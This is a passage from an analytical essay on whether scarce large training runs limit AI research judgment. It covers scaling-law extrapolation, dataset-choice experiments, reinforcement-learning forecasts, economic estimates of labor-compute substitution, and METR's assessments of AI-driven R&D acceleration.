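Some researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* attributes this to poor tuning. Its researchers fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 million and 134 million for validation, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. They chose hyperparameters at random and varied how many configurations they tried at each size.

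With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. The researchers counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on the test size, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut that error by 98%. Even without these refinements, a rough law was visible.

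Small models are harder to tune because fewer configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance of finding at least one configuration this good in n random tries is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share of good ones. Four tries give a 73% chance for the larger model but only 28% for the smaller, which needs 16 tries to reach 73%. A researcher who gives every size four tries will often make the smallest models look worse than they are, which distorts the slope of the trend across sizes.

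The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of independent directions that matter near the best configuration, and it falls to about one as models grow. With M random tries, the expected error from imperfect tuning shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Trying 16 times as many configurations therefore cuts the error to 1/4 when γ = 4 and to 1/256 when γ = 1.

This much tuning is feasible because tiny models take so little compute to train. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. One run with 1 billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Running 256 models at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters takes about a third of the compute of a single run at 1 billion. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip.

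#### A test on an old question

The researchers tried their method on a question that once took the field nearly three years to settle. A transformer needs normalization layers to keep its internal values within a stable range. The original design put them after each block's output joins the main path through the network (post-norm), and a 2018 design moved them before the block (pre-norm). A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. Pre-norm became generally accepted only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

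*Small-Scale Experiments* trained 511 post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, plus 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. By the rates above, all these runs together took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with 1 billion parameters. The paper fitted each law to the two smaller sizes and checked it at the largest, where each run took 16 times as much compute as one at the middle size.

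Pre-norm scaled better than post-norm over the tested sizes and was easier to tune. Good pre-norm configurations became much more common as models grew, while many post-norm runs still settled at a worse loss. On easy benchmarks, both designs had similar accuracy at the same loss, so loss alone was enough to compare them.

But the researchers already knew which design had won, and their extrapolations alone would not have identified it. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves crossed and predicted lower loss for post-norm at sizes larger than any they had trained. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it did better at sizes close to those they had trained and because post-norm was harder to tune. These are good reasons, but weighing them takes the kind of judgment that the formula was supposed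 to replace.

### What the irreducible loss does to a forecast

The same weakness affects most long extrapolations. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted a scaling law to each of several independent samples of 128 runs at 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because their estimates of the irreducible loss were very different. Small models' losses are so far above the irreducible loss that they are little help in estimating it.

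As a made-up example, suppose one researcher fits 1.5 + 2.0 × C^(−0.100) and another fits 1.8 + 1.7 × C^(−0.1237), where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute, in multiples of the smallest run | Loss by the fit with floor 1.5 | Loss by the fit with floor 1.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.34 | 2.1% |
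| 10,000,000 | 1.90 | 2.03 | 7.0% |

If both have data only from the first three rows, ordinary noise between runs could hide the difference. The forecasts differ by 2% a hundred times beyond the data, and by the last row the gap is far larger than the gap between most competing methods. More tuning reduces the noise, but the lab also needs larger runs, because they get closer to the floor.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that leaving out the floor made predictions less accurate. It fitted formulas to the smaller models in the public Pythia series and predicted the larger ones' loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from long passages. The typical error was about 22% without a floor, but with one it fell to 6% for one version of the series and 10% for the other.

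An error in the exponent also affects the prediction more as the gap between the largest test run and the target widens. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the effect increases with the logarithm of that gap. An exponent that is wrong by 0.005 changes the predicted reducible loss by 2.3% over a 100-fold gap and by 5.9% over a 100,000-fold gap.

### Tests with larger models

Forecasts that start from larger runs have done well. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from a series of smaller models, the largest of which took about 1/130 as much compute. The method predicts the whole training curve. A scaling law gives the final loss, and the curve shape learned from the small runs gives the loss at every earlier point, because the curves of different models have nearly the same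 shape once rescaled.

The forecast was off by 0.34% on average and at most 0.68%, and it came within 0.3% of the final loss. However, Bu and colleagues fitted the curve's shape partly to three early checkpoints of MAI-Base-2 itself and took the formula for the final loss from Microsoft. A lab could not have made exactly this forecast before starting the run. It could still use such a forecast during a run, because a loss that drifts from the predicted curve early is a reason to stop and investigate.

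An error of 0.3% is larger than it sounds. Microsoft's formula for the final loss is

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

MAI-Base-2 used 80 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate. The formula then gives a loss of 0.804, which is 0.108 above the floor. An error of 0.3% in the total loss is about 2.2% of this reducible part, equivalent to roughly 13% of the run's compute. That is accurate enough to decide whether a run is worth doing, but many improvements change the loss by about as much as the error. Comparing two designs on the same ladder is probably more reliable than forecasting either alone, since some errors affect both equally.

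*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a stricter test, using models trained on particle physics data instead of text. The researchers fitted a formula to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations before training five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. All five finished within 0.66% of the predicted loss.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) started from very small models and got a worse result. It used models with 14 million and 30 million parameters to predict results for models with up to 600 million, some of which saw the same text as many as 64 times. The typical error was about 8%. The paper presents this as a clean transfer, and it may be good enough for deciding how much data to collect, but the error is much too large for choosing between similar methods.

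#### Which way of extrapolating works best

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) found that no prediction method is best in general. Its researchers trained over 1,000 language models and over 1,000 models that match images with text, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the result of any similar run in a fraction of a second. This let them repeat whole scaling studies with little compute. They tested each method by using it to predict, from runs below a compute limit, the lowest loss at 20 times that limit.

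They compared a simple power law, as in Kaplan and colleagues' work, with the formula in p and d. When they spread the runs evenly over model sizes, the formula in p and d came closer to the true loss, but the power law improved more steadily as they added runs. When an adaptive search chose the runs, favoring promising configurations, the power law did better for language models and the other formula for image-text models. The adaptive search found good configurations quickly but predicted the best model size poorly, because its runs covered too narrow a range. A lab therefore can't assume that the runs it used to find a good small model will also give it a good forecast.

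The benchmark's substitute for real language-model training had a typical error of 0.27 in loss, far more than the difference between most competing designs. So the benchmark is more useful for identifying methods that fail badly than for ranking good ones.

### Choosing training data

*Small-Scale Experiments* limits its method to changes in the model, because loss no longer tracks ability when the training data changes. A lab choosing between datasets usually has to compare benchmark scores, which are noisier than loss.

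Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often a small experiment picks the better of two datasets. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 pretraining datasets with different sources and filters. With three random starts for each combination, this made 1,050 models. For all 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better scores on ten benchmarks at a small model size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

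Training models with 150 million parameters on two datasets identified the better one for a model with 1 billion about 80% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Each small model took about 1/44 as much compute as the large one. This is useful, but about 60 of the 300 choices would be wrong. A wrong choice may matter little if the two datasets are nearly equal, and random variation could move a large model's score by as much as 2 percentage points.

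Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws fitted to several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. This is surprising, because they often saw one dataset overtake another as models grew, which can't be predicted from a ranking at one size. Extrapolating noisy scores probably introduced about as many mistakes as it corrected.

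Measuring the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, helped much more. With this score, experiments using 0.01% of the large model's compute identified the better dataset over 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests on which small models otherwise gave almost no guidance. Two mathematics tests remained nearly unpredictable.

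Some benchmarks work better than others partly for statistical reasons. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. Neither measure alone was a good predictor of how often results from small models identified the right dataset, but their ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks. If scores differ by 1 point between checkpoints, a benchmark is therefore much more useful when datasets differ by 10 points than when they differ by 3.

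A lab can improve the ratio without training larger models. Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by averaging scores over several checkpoints and by dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. They also used models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion. On four of the 30 benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, the error was about 2% to 3%. On the noisier of these four, the small error could be partly luck, because the large model's score varied between checkpoints.

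*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better in a small run. Many teams test every dataset with the same training settings, so they may choose the dataset that suits those settings instead of the one that would be best for a well-tuned large model.

Loss on a fixed set of texts is easier to forecast than benchmark scores. *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted its formula only to models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted loss for new mixes of high- and low-quality data and for models with up to 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. But a lab that picks the mix with the lowest predicted loss still has to check that the texts used to measure loss represent what it wants the model to do.

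*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly, with an average error below 3 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The fit excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method needs models that already show some of the ability being tested.

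Repeating an experiment at several sizes can show whether a change's effect will reverse at full scale, if the largest test is close enough to full size. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of several recommendation systems at Meta. In one, adding each film's genre to the model's inputs made it worse in a small run but better at full scale. A curve fitted to a series of runs revealed the trend, and across more than 40 changes the method accurately separated helpful ones from useless and harmful ones. But five runs at 10% to 50% of full size, with data reduced to match, used 55% as much compute as one full run. A lab could not devote that much compute to testing each change to its largest model.

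### Reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested predictions of reinforcement learning over much shorter distances. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

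The ceiling matters most for a long run, but it can be hard to see in early results. Suppose two methods start at 25% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 55% and makes half its gain in 2,000 chip-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 65% but takes 6,000 chip-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 hours the faster method leads by 40% to 35%. They are equal at 10,000, and at 100,000 the slower one leads by 63% to 54%. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, such as small batches that did better early on and worse later.

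The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended to 100,000 closely matched the actual results. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 chip-hours held up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same method gave ceilings that varied by about 2 percentage points either way, so a lab can't reliably choose between methods whose ceilings differ by less than that.

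The researchers chose their method in runs of up to 16,000 hours, then used it for 100,000. This is a larger gap, but they did not run the rejected methods for as long, so they could not confirm that the ranking held.

These forecasts extrapolate from a run already under way, so a lab has to complete the first half of a run to predict the second, whereas a pretraining forecast can start from runs that use less than 1% of the target's compute. The fitted curve also applies to only one base model. The mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, which no one could have predicted from the smaller model's curve.

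Later work found similar limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts at twice the compute used to fit them were very reliable in mathematics but less consistent in coding and planning. It also notes that most runs end long before their performance levels off, so there is little data for estimating the ceiling. Estimating the irreducible loss from small pretraining runs is difficult for the same reason.

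Two projects tried to predict further ahead. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that forecasts were accurate at 10 to 100 times the fitted compute, but it tested them in the computer game Craftax, not on language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted one law to pretraining and reinforcement learning together, then predicted results for model sizes left out of the fit. A lab needs this kind of prediction for a new base model, but the largest model in the study had only 680 million parameters, and the researchers warn that errors for bigger models would be at least as large as those measured at that size.

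### How the tested distances compare with what labs need

A lab planning a run of 10²⁷ operations has to extrapolate a hundredfold from a near-frontier experiment, or at least a thousandfold from small runs. Researchers have successfully predicted loss across a hundredfold gap, so the second premise is weak for a lab that can afford several near-frontier experiments and keeps its data fixed. The premise is stronger for a lab that has only small runs, and strongest for reinforcement learning on a new base model. But the largest target run in these tests, MAI-Base-2, used 2.4% as much compute as the largest run to date. The table gives the largest gap for each type of decision.

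| Decision | Largest gap tested | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: loss of one design | About 130 times the compute (Bu and colleagues) | Within 0.3% of final loss, with help from three early checkpoints |
| Architecture: choice between two designs | 16 times the compute (*Small-Scale Experiments*) | Right choice at the sizes tested; beyond them, the forecast depends on the assumed floor |
| Tuning | 20 times the parameters (*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*) | Benefits of the small model's settings persisted |
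| Data mix: choice between two datasets | About 10,000 times the compute (Magnusson and colleagues) | Under 20% of choices wrong on the more predictable benchmarks |
| Data mix: loss on fixed texts | Over 4 times the parameters (*InfoLaw*) | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on a language model | About 2.8 times the compute, within one run (Khatri and colleagues) | Close match to the curve; ceiling uncertain by about 2 percentage points |

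## Whether the shortage has slowed AI progress

If the scarcity of large runs had seriously weakened researchers' judgment, progress should have slowed as the largest runs outgrew the compute available for testing. There is no clear sign of a slowdown, but researchers disagree about why. Some think large experiments matter little, while others think something else made up for the lack of them.

### Ten years with fewer near-frontier experiments

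Tom Davidson argues that they matter little in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The question there is whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. A sceptic could answer that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and that a fixed supply of chips allows only a fixed number of them. Since each uses 1% of the compute of the largest run, that number is

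N = 100 × R / C

where R is the compute available for research and C is the compute of the largest run. More efficient algorithms don't raise N, because they improve the experiments and the largest run by the same factor.

Davidson replies to the sceptic that if near-frontier experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the previous ten years, but it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the supply could support fewer near-frontier experiments.

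N probably fell by a large factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the total supply of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Over ten years at those rates, N would shrink 7- to 64-fold. The compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Progress clearly did not collapse, though a seven-year average can't rule out a moderate slowdown within that period.

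Davidson's N is a worldwide total, though, and a lab learns mainly from its own experiments. If a lab's largest run always takes the same share of its research compute, the lab can run the same number of near-frontier experiments per largest run, however large those runs become. The worldwide total could fall because fewer organisations can afford to compete, while the leading labs run as many of these experiments as before. Nobody has published the ten years of figures from a single lab that would show whether this has happened.

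Labs' staff also grew two- to threefold a year around 2023, according to estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the number of researchers doubles while the rate of progress stays the same, each researcher contributes half as much. Economists usually explain this pattern by ideas getting harder to find, but a growing shortage of informative experiments would also produce it. Steady progress therefore shows that the shortage did not stop researchers, but it may still have made each of them less productive.

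### Why progress could have stayed steady

Josephson's explanation is that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips are probably enough to identify promising methods. A hundred H100s do about 2.4 × 10²² operations in a week, eight times as many as the largest runs in one of the analyses that corrected the rule for sizing models.

If most methods can be judged at a fixed size, the number of useful experiments can rise while the number of near-frontier experiments falls. Suppose a lab has 10²⁴ operations for research, its largest run takes 10²³, and most methods can be judged at 10²². It can run 1,000 near-frontier experiments, each using 1% of the largest run's compute, or 100 experiments at 10²². If its research compute grows 3.3-fold a year and its largest run grows 4.5-fold, then after three years it can run only about 390 near-frontier experiments but about 3,600 at 10²².

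This supports Davidson's view that near-frontier experiments are not essential. It does not support the hope that progress would continue without more chips, because the number of experiments at 10²² would stop growing if the supply of chips did. Josephson's account is encouraging for an AI system learning research judgment, because there would be thousands of the outcomes it needs.

Measured progress may also partly reflect the growth of compute. If a method's gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, a lab that adopted it, discovered nothing else, and made its runs 4.6 times larger each year would still appear to become about 1.6 times more efficient annually. This effect could be substantial, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.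 Researchers could have been finding fewer good methods each year without any slowdown in measured frontier progress, because larger runs could have raised the value of the old methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress in small runs more directly. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. To compare models trained on different data, they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

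Researchers can look for better data by trial and error in small runs, so a shortage of large runs may not have slowed that work much. But Patel and Han think that model research mattered more than the 3.7 suggests. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impractically slow. Much of the research solved such problems, and it did more to make large amounts of compute usable than to save compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations measures little of this benefit, because models that small rarely have these problems. Patel and Han also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity. Their results therefore don't show how fast progress would have been at full size if labs could have done more large runs.

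### Whether better researchers can replace experiments

Economists approach the same disagreement by asking how easily labor can replace compute or experiments in AI research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to their relative prices. Labor can make up for a lack of compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers would reach a ceiling unless compute grew too. Davidson calculates that a σ close to 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed.

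Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. Researchers with plenty of time could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones, while a washing-machine factory has fewer such options. Davidson also points out that estimates from other industries measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more skilled. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and skill includes more than judgment, but the survey suggests that people in the field expect large gains from better decisions with the same chips.

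Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab minimises its costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. With 27 yearly observations, they got σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee, so labor and compute replace each other easily.

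They then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments in place of total compute. They wrote the number of such experiments as

E = x × K / K_train

where K_train is training compute and x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If experiments at 1% of full size are informative enough, x is 100 and E is the same as N. This time σ came out at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With σ at zero, extra researchers are useless unless the lab can also do more near-frontier experiments.

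#### Why the two estimates disagree

The estimates differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. At the growth rates given earlier, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year, but the largest run grows 4.6-fold, so an experiment at 1% of its size costs about 3.4 times as much each year. Over the same period, the labs shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If the relevant input is total compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace staff. If the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, they were spending a growing share of their money on something that had become much more expensive, which they would do only if staff could not replace it.

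Other versions of the analysis gave similar results, with one exception.

| Version | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

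Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with the different compute prices, the estimate in the first column falls below 1, which would make even total compute a mild bottleneck.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four labs in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. If it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, σ is unaffected, but a change in the true ratio over time could affect σ. Using a fixed ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments per year constant in their data, whereas Davidson's argument starts from a fall in that number. The second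 estimate therefore depends, in effect, only on how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

They don't claim to know which version is right. The version with total compute has better data. But if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

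The estimates matter for research judgment mainly because of x, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant. They note that this would be reasonable if AI systems were no better at extrapolating than people. A lab whose researchers or AI systems can draw reliable conclusions at a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth can do ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips. Better judgment would therefore ease the shortage that is supposed to keep judgment from improving. But it is hard to tell whether x has risen, because a lab can confirm an extrapolation to full size only by doing a full-size run.

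### When AI systems improve AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a model from September 2026 to ask whether AI progress could accelerate on its own, without more human researchers or training compute. The condition is

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. The model measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and puts the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if a one-point increase in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation based on reports by AI engineers puts the increase in productivity at about 9%, so the feedback is about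 60% as strong as the condition requires, though it seems to be getting stronger.

This calculation does not account for scale-dependent progress. The figure of 6.5 comes from measuring how capability rises with training compute, and it applies to better algorithms only if doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The two effects can differ if algorithms improve faster at the frontier than in small runs.

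The return to research also depends on scale. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise by a fifth. At the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold, it would be 2.7 times as high. A lab that stopped enlarging its training runs might progress at closer to the lower rate, because its existing methods would no longer become more valuable as runs grew. How soon AI systems could drive progress by themselves therefore depends partly on how much past progress came from larger runs. The same uncertainty weakens Davidson's argument.

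### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

The most recent evidence points to faster progress despite the shortage. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Scaling laws alone would predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less as it approaches its floor.

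Mowshowitz takes the record as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. If AI systems caused the acceleration by choosing better designs, they must have acquired useful judgment despite having few results from large runs to learn from. But they could also have helped by writing code faster or running more small experiments, and a loss curve doesn't show whether the gains came from these or from better choices.

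The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the initial break. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share was therefore at most 1 percent in January, and most of the design of a model that appeared in the following weeks would have come from earlier work.

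gw offers an explanation that relies on public information about OpenAI. The break coincides with a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all the improvements together and quickly make its runs larger. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If the largest runs take three or four months, that leaves time for one more run after Spud, or for a few that overlap. gw doesn't claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

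Anthropic's record fits fairly well with the explanation that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was almost flat. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate since.

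The backlog should run out eventually, and loss should then fall more slowly. Loss was still falling in November, when OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken about 16 months. Spare chips could still explain it, so the next few models will be a better test.

If gw is right, the episode is evidence both for and against the idea that scarce runs limit judgment. OpenAI's researchers spent two years choosing improvements with little feedback from successful large pretraining runs, and when they combined them, the result was much better than the earlier trend. Their judgment from smaller experiments must have been good enough for most of the changes to work together at full size. But if the delay came from wrong decisions that only large runs exposed, the shortage may have delayed OpenAI's progress in pretraining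 by up to two years. Outsiders don't know why the earlier attempts failed, so they can't tell how much of the delay better judgment would have prevented.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had much better access when it examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers tasks with checkable answers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

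METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen only 1.2-fold without AI's help. But METR had no decisive evidence for the estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. They may have sped up research mostly by helping people carry out their ideas, which does not require good judgment about large runs.

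Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even for those who saw it, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a comment on METR's report, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each lab sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, which were still weak.

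In Epoch AI's study of capability trends, three of the four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits, which may be why progress on that test did not accelerate.

If reinforcement learning explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, progress sped up in the part of training where a lab can try many alternatives on one base model. That fits the idea that people learn faster when they see more outcomes. Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models fits it too. The evidence is only suggestive, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was also new, and new methods often improve quickly at first.

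Alternatively, a single model may account for much of the apparent change. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope. dprkay still thinks that progress is now about twice as fast, but that it was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. With so few large models, one unusually good one can change the estimated trend, so the people measuring progress have the same small-sample problem as the people designing the runs.

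### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Two broad measures of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no change at the time of OpenAI's break in loss, as three METR researchers noted in December 2026. Techkoll reports their hypothesis, which comes from a note that received less review than METR's full reports. The researchers think models differ in how well they use many output tokens as well as in how well they predict each one. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher even if its base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both kinds of improvement raise scores.

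An index could rise steadily while the sources of its gains change. Suppose it rises by 15 points in one year, 3 from lower pretraining loss and 12 from better use of output tokens. The next year it rises by 15 again, but 11 points come from lower loss and 4 from better use of tokens. Pretraining contributed almost four times as much in the second year, though the index rose at the same rate.

If the METR researchers are right, steady progress on such an index reveals little about a lab's judgment in pretraining, where the shortage of outcomes is worst. OpenAI's models kept getting more capable through 2024 and 2025, while its pretraining loss hardly moved. Anyone looking only at capability scores would have concluded that the shortage of large runs was harmless, just when OpenAI was having the most trouble with those runs.

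## What tests show about AI systems predicting research outcomes

A lab's overall progress depends on coding speed, chips and much else besides judgment. Researchers can test judgment more directly by describing an experiment to an AI system without the result and scoring the system's prediction. Current systems do better than chance in most of these tests and have beaten specialists in a few. But the experiments whose compute is known used about a millionth as much as the largest training run, or less.

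### Picking the better of two published ideas

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on their 6,000 pairs of competing ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They tested it on 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so success probably also depends on how much a model already knows about AI research.

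The comparison with human specialists was much smaller, covering 45 pairs in language processing. Panels of five specialists judged the pairs, with each person spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the AI system was right on 29. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best specialist on each topic, whom they chose after seeing the answers, the human score rose to 27. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system probably has real skill, but 45 pairs are too few to establish how far it surpasses good specialists.

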